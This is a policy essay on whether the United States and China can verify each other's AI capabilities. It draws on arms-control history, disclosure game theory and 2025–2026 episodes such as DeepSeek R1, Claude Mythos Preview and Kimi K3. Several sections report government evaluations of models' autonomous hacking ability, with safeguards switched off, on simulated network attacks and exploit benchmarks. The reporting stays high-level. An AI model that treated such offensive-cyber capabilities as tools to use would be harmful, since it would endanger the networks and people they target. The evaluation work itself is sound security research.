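| 0.1 points | 64% | 91% | Yes |
| 0.2 points | 76% | 61% | No |

As inspections reveal more, better detection is needed, because A can insist on a larger share and B has less to lose by cheating.

In the first row, inspections don't affect the military balance. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is then always possible, no matter how tempting cheating is. A could watch B continuously, and B would have no reason to refuse. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two countries that can both arm and find similar results.

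The great powers faced this problem between the world wars. They limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build in a yard that spies can watch. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, which France wanted and Britain opposed. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried that inspections would show the French that Britain could hardly keep its promise to defend them against Germany.

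Britain faced a problem similar to that of a country asked to prove that its compute is below a ceiling. Inspectors checking British stocks against a limit could have learned how small those stocks were, which is what Britain wanted to hide. A better inspection method might have protected other secrets, such as factory processes, but it could have protected this one only by confirming that Britain was under the limit without showing how far under. Coe and Vaynman's result about harmless inspections therefore doesn't mean that leak-proof technology would make a deal possible, because the fact that inspectors confirm must also be harmless to reveal.

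Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, for instance, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

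Coe and Vaynman also apply their theory to Iraq, where they think Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly because he feared a coup. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. The security service that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his protection. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. "No evidence" seems too strong given Saddam's FBI interviews, though they may be unreliable. Fear of a coup and fear of Iran would both have given him a reason to keep inspectors out.

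AI probably falls on the difficult side of this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they resemble civilian products and are not large physical objects. AI models share both traits, though the data centres that hold them are about as easy to find as shipyards.

### Capabilities that survive being shown

A government could show inspectors one capability and keep the rest secret. But Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that only some capabilities remain useful once revealed. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, while a technique for disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may stop working because the enemy can fix the flaw. Yet the technique can't deter anyone as long as its owner keeps it secret.

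Green and Long suggest that before revealing a capability, a government ask whether it could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme, CANOPY WING, to disrupt the Soviet military's control of its forces, including nuclear ones. It would have been hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so hiding it made sense. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released Soviet air defence conversations that the United States had intercepted when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which showed that Moscow was lying about the incident. The Americans had other ways to listen and could expect the Soviet air defence forces to be slow to change their procedures.

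Governments have good reason to worry that revealing a capability will prompt countermeasures. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to regain part of the ability they had lost.

Much of the earlier research concluded that states have little reason to show such capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that long peacetime rivalries are an exception, because a state can gain politically from impressing its rival for years before any war. They argue that a state is more likely to show a capability if it could duplicate that capability and doubts that its rival can respond.

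A state may also be able to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but, by one account, fed them false information about the technology. As of 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020) recommends this approach in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long's article. He adds that total secrecy has a military drawback because forces can't practise realistically with a weapon they must hide. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes a more aggressive approach, in which a state reveals just enough to make its rivals waste money on defences against something they only partly understand.

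For AI, the answers to Green and Long's questions depend on what a government wants to show. A list of unpatched flaws in a rival's power grid resembles CANOPY WING, since one demonstration could lead the rival to fix them. A model that is generally good at finding flaws is easier to show, because it can look for others after the rival patches whatever the demonstration exposed. If rivals are only a few months behind, the owner also gives up little by showing the model, since they will soon have a similar one.

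Even a demonstration that preserved the model's military value could shrink the owner's lead if the rival responded by speeding up its own work.

### When silence looks like an admission

A state's silence can itself give information away. Economists have studied this using sellers who know more than their customers about what they are selling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that if sellers can prove their quality for free, nearly all of them will.

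Suppose five sellers have products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they offer a silent seller the average, 60. The sellers with products worth 80 and 100 do better by proving their products' worth. Buyers realise this and offer a silent seller only 40, the average of the other three. Now the seller with a product worth 60 provides proof, which lowers the offer to 30, and so the seller with a product worth 40 does the same. Only the seller with a product worth 20 has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is worth 20. Economists call this unravelling.

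If voluntary disclosure worked among states, governments might not need a treaty to learn about each other's AI, only reliable ways to prove what their own AI can and cannot do. Countries that wanted to deter attacks would prove their strength, starting with the strongest, and rivals would conclude that silent countries were weak. If countries mostly wanted to look harmless, the weakest would disclose first, and silence would suggest a dangerous programme.

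Unravelling can stop for several reasons, the simplest being that proof is expensive. If proof costs 25 points, the seller with a product worth 40 would keep only 15 after proving its value, but would get at least 20 by staying silent. A state that proves its capabilities to inspectors also risks revealing whatever else they might see.

Another reason, which the economist Ronald Dye described in 1985, is that some sellers may have no proof to offer. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) mentions this reason among several. Suppose half of the sellers at every level of quality have no proof, and buyers can't tell which half. Buyers then offer a silent seller about 51 points, because many silent sellers have good products but no proof. Sellers who could prove that their products are worth 20 or 40 would rather stay silent and take the 51.

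Neither the United States nor China currently has a method that the other would trust for proving the size of its largest training run, so a rival can't conclude much from the lack of proof. With better methods, once everyone knew that a country could easily prove its training runs were below a certain size, its refusal to do so would start to look suspicious. A government that expects to want secrecy therefore has a reason not to develop such methods, or not to install them in its data centres.

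Proof can also hurt the party that provides it if the other side uses the truth against it. An employer who knew the lowest wage a worker would accept, for example, would offer exactly that. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations of this kind and finds that in some equilibria the party with evidence is worse off than if it had none. Likewise, if a state proved exactly how much pressure it could withstand, its rival might apply that much.

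### Weak and strong states that both keep quiet

All the sellers in the example want to look better than they are, but states may not all want to exaggerate. A weak state might want to look stronger so that nobody takes advantage of it, while a strong one might want to look weaker so that its rivals don't speed up their AI development or attack.

In the hypothetical example below, a state is either weak or strong in AI and does not say which. Its rival can press it for concessions, speed up its own AI programme, or wait.

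| Rival's choice | Rival's result if the state is weak | Rival's result if it is strong | Weak state's loss | Strong state's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 4 | −6 | 5 | 1 |
| Speed up | −4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rival would pressure the state if it knew the state was weak, and would speed up its own AI development if it knew the state was strong. The state loses 5 points either way. If the state stays silent and the rival thinks weakness and strength are equally likely, the rival would lose points on average by taking either action, so it waits and the state loses nothing.

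Even if the rival leans towards one answer, the state has no reason to offer proof, so unravelling never starts. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the state is strong, and so speeds up. A strong state then loses 5 points with or without proof. A weak state loses 1 point if it lets the rival go on thinking it is probably strong, and 5 if it proves it is weak.

This fits a theoretical result by Hagenbach and colleagues that DiGiovanni and Clifton cite in an earlier version of their work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022). Unravelling is guaranteed if there is no circle of types in which each would like to pass for the next. Weak states that want to look strong and strong states that want to look weak form such a circle, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

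If China proved that none of its training runs had exceeded some modest amount of compute, Washington would also learn that its export controls were working and have a reason to keep them. Proof of a large American lead could help Chinese officials argue for a bigger AI budget. A state that is about level with its rival may not want to prove that either, since in models of more decisive races, both sides cut corners when they learn that they are close.

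A state racing to superintelligence could face a much greater danger from proving its strength. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would run a serious risk of war unless its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or still thought they could win. Proof of a commanding lead would remove the last two protections. Daley (2026) proposes in *Proving the Negative* that states give rivals advance notice of large training runs, but acknowledges that a leader that expected its advantage to last would have little reason to do so.

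Strong states sometimes advertise their capabilities, as the United States did in Gilpatric's 1961 speech, and the missiles he described would still work after the Soviets heard about them. A strong state prefers silence when it worries more about being overtaken than about being tested. The leaders in the AI race seem more worried about being overtaken.

### Keeping rivals guessing at the risk of war

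Silence about capabilities can raise the risk of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon gives two reasons why states fight when a negotiated settlement would leave both better off. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If both states expect to win, they may not find terms that both will accept.

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) ask where the private information comes from. They model two states that start with no secrets from each other, invest in military strength, then bargain in a crisis and go to war if bargaining fails. They show that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war. They think this helps explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree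 about who is stronger.

Predictable arming can be unstable. Suppose, for example, that everyone expects a country to build ten missiles, and its rival makes concessions to match. If the rival can't count the missiles, the country could secretly build none and receive the same concessions. The rival knows this, so it can't rely on its expectation and may offer less. But if it offers too little, a country that did build the missiles might fight, so neither side can settle on a predictable choice.

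In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a country also arms only some of the time, but the resulting doubt can make an attack less likely. The results differ largely because doubt can either make a rival afraid to attack or lead it to offer too little in a negotiation. Doubt about AI could have either effect. Chinese officials unsure how good American cyber models are might hesitate to provoke the United States, or might refuse terms they would have accepted if they had known how good the models were.

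Secrecy about a programme in progress can be even more dangerous. Debs and Monteiro (2013) find in *Known Unknowns* that peace holds when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large build-up. If a state might complete an investment in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the investment exists. A strong state that hid its AI to avoid an attack could therefore be attacked on suspicion, as could a weak state with nothing to hide.

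Coe and Vaynman argue that the weak state doesn't prove its innocence because its rival can't promise not to exploit what monitoring would reveal. Without this problem, they argue, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible.

### Disclosure on condition

A state that stays silent because it fears how its rival will use the truth might disclose it once the rival has bound itself not to use it that way. DiGiovanni and Clifton study this possibility with an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers to divide it, and country 2 can accept or fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspectors who measured the army's strength would learn where it is.

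Suppose a weak country 2 would win a war 30 percent of the time and a strong one 70 percent of the time, and fighting costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. A weak country 2 can then expect 20 percent of the value from a war, and a strong one 60 percent. If country 1 thinks there is a 40 percent chance that country 2 is strong, it does best by offering 20 percent. A weak country 2 accepts this. A strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with an expected 20 percent.

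A strong country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, and country 1 would then offer it 60 percent. But country 1 would also attack the weak point. If the attack took away 15 percentage points, country 2 would end up with 45 percent, so it would prefer the war.

Now suppose country 1 can commit in advance to offer 65 percent if inspectors find a strong army, and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then admits the inspectors and gets 65 percent instead of 60, while country 1 keeps 35 percent instead of 20. A weak country 2 can't get the better offer, because inspectors would see that its army is weak.

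DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this. If each side can make its actions and disclosures depend on the others' commitments, any outcome can be stable as long as it gives each side at least what it could secure when the others try to punish it. This includes every such outcome in which no side could do better without another doing worse.

The arrangement could easily become circular, since each side might wait for the other to commit first. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having the players act through computer programs that can simulate each other. Each program usually cooperates only if its simulation shows that the other would cooperate too. With a small probability it cooperates without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent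 of the largest payoff in the game.

Another problem is that a program's code may contain the secrets it is supposed to protect. One suggestion is for AI agents to put copies of themselves in a sealed digital box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose. The copies cannot do anything else outside the box, and if one tries to send out more, the box deletes its contents.

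DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no human institution or AI system can commit itself that strongly. Governments can sign a treaty before they exchange data, but country 1 can't forget where the weak point is, and its next leader might not feel bound by the treaty. The conditions would be unnecessary if country 2 could prove the strength of its army without revealing the weak point. Country 2 would then have good reason to do so at once, and country 1 would infer from a refusal that the army was weak.

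## How governments have reacted to news of rivals' AI

Washington and Beijing have made no such promises about AI. They learn about each other's models mainly from what companies publish, and they can use that information however they like. Four disclosures in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether such news calms governments or pushes them to compete harder.

Speeches are weak evidence of how a government reacted to news of a rival's AI, because politicians were already talking about an AI race before the news came. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites President Biden's farewell address of January 15, 2025, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model five days later. Spending and restrictions are better evidence, but only if the government had not already planned them.

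### DeepSeek R1

In early 2025, most investors and officials believed that better AI required ever more compute. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how this belief shaped investment portfolios, plans for power grids and American export controls. If that belief was right, a country that couldn't buy the best chips would stay behind in AI.

R1 was competitive with its American rivals, though it used a small fraction of the compute that people assumed they needed. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips Nvidia had weakened so it could legally sell them in China.

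Anyone could download R1 and test it, but the weights did not show how many chips DeepSeek had used or whether it had obtained some illegally. The two governments argued mostly about these questions, which outsiders could not settle.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's R1 model the "Sputnik moment" for AI. President Trump called it a "wake-up call", as Brown notes in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 for coming out of nowhere and putting China in the lead. Investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27.

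Liu and Widder compared what officials and the public in the United States and China wrote about DeepSeek over the following months. American officials took DeepSeek's Nvidia chips as evidence that restricted chips were getting past the export controls, and a House committee asked whether they were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said the chips proved that the controls had failed, and argued that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. Users of the American forum Reddit were more interested in Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers who cheered DeepSeek also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

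Liu and Widder think that talk of a race reinforces itself. People use it to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof that there is a race. This helps explain how people with opposite beliefs could each take the same model as confirmation. But Liu and Widder also call "who is winning?" the wrong question, which goes too far. Testers can measure which of two models is better at breaking into a network, and a government planning its defences needs to know that.

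It is harder to show that R1 changed what either government did. The day after its release, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, but the companies behind the plan must have started work on it well before. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant them. Officials would probably not have relaxed chip controls so soon if R1 had convinced them that the controls were vital, although trade negotiations with China also played a part. Beijing did not need R1 as a reason to invest either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates a state-led push for rapid AI development to 2017, when China already accounted for 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI.

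R1 may have had more influence on safety rules. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said the United States had to win the AI race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this way of thinking led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. The race models similarly predict that competitors will take fewer precautions when a rival turns out to be close. But American politicians were already talking this way before R1, so R1 probably strengthened the argument rather than creating it.

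### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It shared the model through Project Glasswing with a group of American companies and the Linux Foundation so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Chinese officials could read about what the model had done, such as finding a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video library, but they could not try it themselves.

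Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test Mythos Preview and found that it succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

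AISI reported that a later version of the same model completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck, given so few attempts, but the later version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. A test result for an unreleased model can therefore go out of date without any public sign that the model has changed.

AISI's tests were a check by an ally, and a Chinese official who distrusted both Anthropic and the British government could not confirm the results, so this was not verified transparency. Still, few Chinese commentators seem to have doubted the results. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates early reactions from China, describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as grudging respect.

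These commentators were more worried about being shut out. The Chinese outlet Founder Park pointed out that competitors had grown used to companies selling their best models. If that stopped, trailing labs could no longer distil the leading models and would struggle even to learn how they worked. Analysts at the Chinese office of IDC, a consulting firm, warned that Glasswing's members could quickly fix flaws that Mythos found, while Chinese companies using the same software would have to find those flaws themselves.

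IDC's complaint is partly justified. Developers publish their fixes to open-source software, so Chinese users can install them too. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes anyone who is slow to install it an easier target.

Later in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore. The company refused. According to Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, the request alarmed the White House, and American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Asking for access might have been a reasonable way for Beijing to verify a frightening claim, but anyone who could test the model could also use it to attack.

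The Chinese security company 360 responded in June with what it called a domestic version of Mythos. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, described the American model as a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. He also warned that without an equivalent, China would suffer a second period of "one-way transparency", in which attackers could see its weaknesses but it could not see them (TMTPost, *周鸿祎：AI对网络安全形成降维打击，360发布“中国版Mythos”*, 2026).

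360 claimed that its system had found 3,432 software flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. The company offered its tools first to Chinese technology firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Zhou had a product to sell. The number of flaws also does not show how the system compares with Mythos, since finding many minor flaws can be easier than turning one serious flaw into a working attack. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also attributes the claim to the company.

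### What Beijing and Washington did about Mythos

There is little public evidence of how the Chinese government reacted, and much of it comes from anonymous sources or accounts linked to the state. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in July to discuss restricting access to Chinese models. Beijing also called Anthropic's coding tool a security back door, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026). These moves may have been responses to American accusations of theft as much as to Mythos.

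In August, sources told Bloomberg that Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as possible offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, the officials were drawing up countermeasures, including sanctions, but had no immediate plans to use them unless Washington acted against Chinese AI companies first.

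Later that month, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that, before any substantive talks, the United States prove that its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also accused Washington of trying to make its safety boundaries the rules for everyone. The demand suggests that some people in Beijing see disclosure as something to bargain over, though it may also have been a way to delay the talks.

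In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Mythos as a risk to the country's infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used it against China. A day after Chen's warning, the country's internet regulator published legally non-binding guidance on AI that listed loss of control as a core risk.

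In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft cited the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It was still open for public comment later that month. The proposal is the most concrete official step after Mythos, but Chinese models were also becoming good at hacking, which gave regulators reason to act apart from Mythos. None of the evidence shows that Beijing spent more on AI because of Mythos.

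In June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive covering two newer models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The controls were partly a response to suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report summarised in TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check whether foreign employees could reach the models through office software.

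ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House's response as, in effect, mandatory licensing and approval for leading models. Learning what an American laboratory could do thus led Washington to impose a check that could slow American releases. A government may become more cautious when it learns about its own country's AI, although arguments about transparency usually concern rivals. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Washington's ad hoc controls on who could use advanced models were undermining its effort to sell American AI to allies, while Chinese models were cheaper and catching up.

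The announcement of Mythos spurred China's security industry and worried its officials, but it may also have made the American and Chinese governments more willing to talk. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* contrasts the new interest in AI risks with the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans stressed misuse and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Complete secrecy would have prevented some of this alarm, at least until someone leaked the model's existence. But Anthropic could not have organised dozens of repairs across the software industry without explaining why they were urgent.

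### Kimi K3

Before July 2026, the conventional wisdom was that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind the American ones. Two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had narrowed to something like "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington over the Chinese model Kimi K3. The evidence behind the alarm was real but narrow. In blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). On a broader set of tests by Artificial Analysis, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but trailed the newest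 American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Moonshot described K3 as comparable to the best American models, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the company acknowledging that K3 still trailed them. The headlines were less careful, though Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) added that American companies were already building stronger models and that K3 may have benefited from distillation and smuggled chips.

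On July 17, the Nasdaq share index fell 1.4 percent. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* says K3 added to a sell-off that was already under way.

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, called K3 "concerning" the same day. The Next Web reported that he blamed American restrictions on data centres, state regulation, and proposals for the government to approve leading models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that he had been arguing that America needed light regulation to stay ahead of China. K3 gave him a reason to oppose checking models before release, which Mythos had given Washington a reason to do.

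### The British and American tests

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published results from joint tests of K3's hacking abilities on July 23, a week after the model's release. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed the benchmark to give models credit for each stage of an attack, from reaching the flawed code and causing a crash to running commands of the attacker's choice.

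China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 earned credit only for the earlier stages of an attack. It never reached the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Zero successes in 41 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, which would still be far below the American models' rate.

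The testers also ran "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. The table combines AISI's earlier results with those reported by NIST, which CAISI is part of.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu | 11 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
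| Best American models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

K3 did worse in July than Mythos Preview had in the spring. If the testers gave the two models similar computing budgets, K3 was more than three months behind on this task. Its one full success still mattered for defenders because it showed that people could download a model able to break into a small, weakly protected network on its own once it had a way in.

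The tests had serious limits. They covered only hacking, so they could not show whether K3 had caught up in coding or science. They were preliminary, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and the estimate of its overall hacking skill was based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results therefore compare the models' abilities, not what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from them.

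### Calmer words and the same restrictions

Sacks took the test results as a sign that the panic over K3 should end. He also said that unreleased American models made the real gap wider than the comparison showed. He could ask American companies about their unreleased models, but he had to guess what Chinese companies had not released.

This is the nearest recent parallel to the satellite photographs that ended fears of a missile gap. Trusted testers evaluated a feared rival's AI and found it weaker than news coverage had suggested, and at least one prominent official calmed down within a week.

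But there is little sign that the government relaxed any restrictions. At the end of July, the administration was reportedly still considering banning Chinese models. By then, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an open letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese distillation "IP theft". Both complaints would apply whether or not K3 was as good as the best American models.

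McGuire even saw the gap as a reason for tougher measures. He thought K3 showed that China was keeping up only by relying on American technology, and recommended cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power. A Chinese company that proved it was behind might get the same response.

The reassurance about hacking did not last long either. In June, a co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have a model to match Mythos by the end of the year. According to a November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American AI developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. NIST called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, which is a weaker claim than parity with Mythos Preview.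 The developer's comparison is the strongest support for the committees' alarm.

The committees concluded that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cyber capabilities. They recommended building American alternatives, tracking where companies use Chinese models, and punishing illicit distillation. They opened their investigation in April, three months before K3, so neither the July scare nor the July test prompted it.

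Estimates of the gap moved back and forth over these months:

| Period or date | Source | Estimated Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | AISI, quoted by Import AI | 6 to 10 months in cyber, for open models |
| Before K3 | AISI, quoted by Import AI | 4 to 7 months in cyber, for open models |
| July 18, 2026 | Fedasiuk, quoted by Shen | weeks, overall |
| July 31, 2026 | McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | 6 to 8 months, overall |
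| November 2026 | House Committee on Homeland Security | no longer safely 6 months in cyber |

Some of these changes reflect real progress, but others come from measuring different things. For example, AISI found that across 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was closest to an American model released 4.3 months earlier. In the multi-step simulated network attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Fedasiuk and McGuire disagreed more sharply, although they wrote about the same model less than two weeks apart. The joint cyber tests came out between their two pieces.

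Public scrutiny may also encourage restraint. When Moonshot cut the hacking skills of its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October, it said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. It removed hacking-related material from the training data while trying to keep general coding skills. The threat of an American ban gave Moonshot a commercial reason to do this, and China's draft export rules had appeared only a week earlier, so the British and American tests were at most one influence.

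### OpenAI's pretraining record

The scares over DeepSeek and Kimi began when a follower appeared to catch up, but in November 2026 a leader, OpenAI, showed that its own progress was speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) presented the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss falls as it gives higher probabilities to the pieces that actually follow. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50 percent.

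Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as companies add compute and data, suggest that improvement should slow. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI also said that AI might bring many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

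METR checked what the figures implied, but the figures came from OpenAI, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the calculation and would still have to trust the company. It also could not easily compare its own models, because OpenAI had measured loss on its own code, which outsiders do not have. Rivals could get a good idea from the disclosure of how much faster OpenAI was improving, but they could not tell how far behind they were. They also could not tell what the newer models could do, since a given fall in loss does not precisely predict skill at hacking or research.

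By early December there was no clear sign of an official response in Washington or Beijing. Two weeks is too short a time to conclude much from this, particularly as budgets take months to change. The record could spur Chinese laboratories even without a government order, because they can learn from it that large improvements in pretraining are still possible. But much of the same progress will become apparent when the next American models go on sale, so OpenAI may only have made it known sooner.

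A planner in Beijing who assumes the worst might already have feared something like this. The record gives officials who expected AI to slow down a reason to hurry, and nothing in it reassures them about how the United States would use a larger lead. If the two governments could also check each other's figures, the record would be more useful to both as a warning of how little time they may have to agree on limits.

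## Partial transparency between the United States and China

A Chinese laboratory cannot check OpenAI's figures, but the two governments could check some facts about each other's AI if they agreed to. Facts about chips, electricity and large training runs would be the easiest to check. Each government most wants to know how capable the other's unreleased models are, but that is much harder to verify.

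### What a training run leaves behind

A big training run needs thousands of advanced chips, which draw power, give off heat and exchange large amounts of data. The compute it uses is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they run.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 calculations a second run at 40 percent of that rate for 90 days, doing about 3 × 10^26 calculations in total. Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate roughly how many chips there are, but not how heavily the chips were used or what for.

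Outsiders need records from the site for that. Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, expects monitors would ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily the owner uses them and perhaps what the training workload looks like.

Chips could produce some of these records. Each chip could hold a secret key that its owner can't read, and use the key to sign a log of its work. Anyone could check the signature, which would no longer match if the owner edited the log. The owner could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the work recorded in the signed logs adds up to less than some limit, without handing over the logs.

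Such a proof covers only the chips in the scheme. If a country declared 500,000 chips and hid another 100,000, every proof about the declared chips could be true while the total was wrong. Inspectors would need a separate count based on manufacturers' and customs records, which smuggling makes unreliable. Both countries would also have to trust the hardware. Chinese officials might reasonably worry about what an American-designed chip was recording, and American officials might worry that someone had tampered with it.

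### Why compute is a poor measure of capability

Even a perfect count of compute would leave a lot of doubt about what a country's AI can do, partly because algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of skill each year, then after three years a training run of 10^26 calculations would produce a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10^26 at the start.

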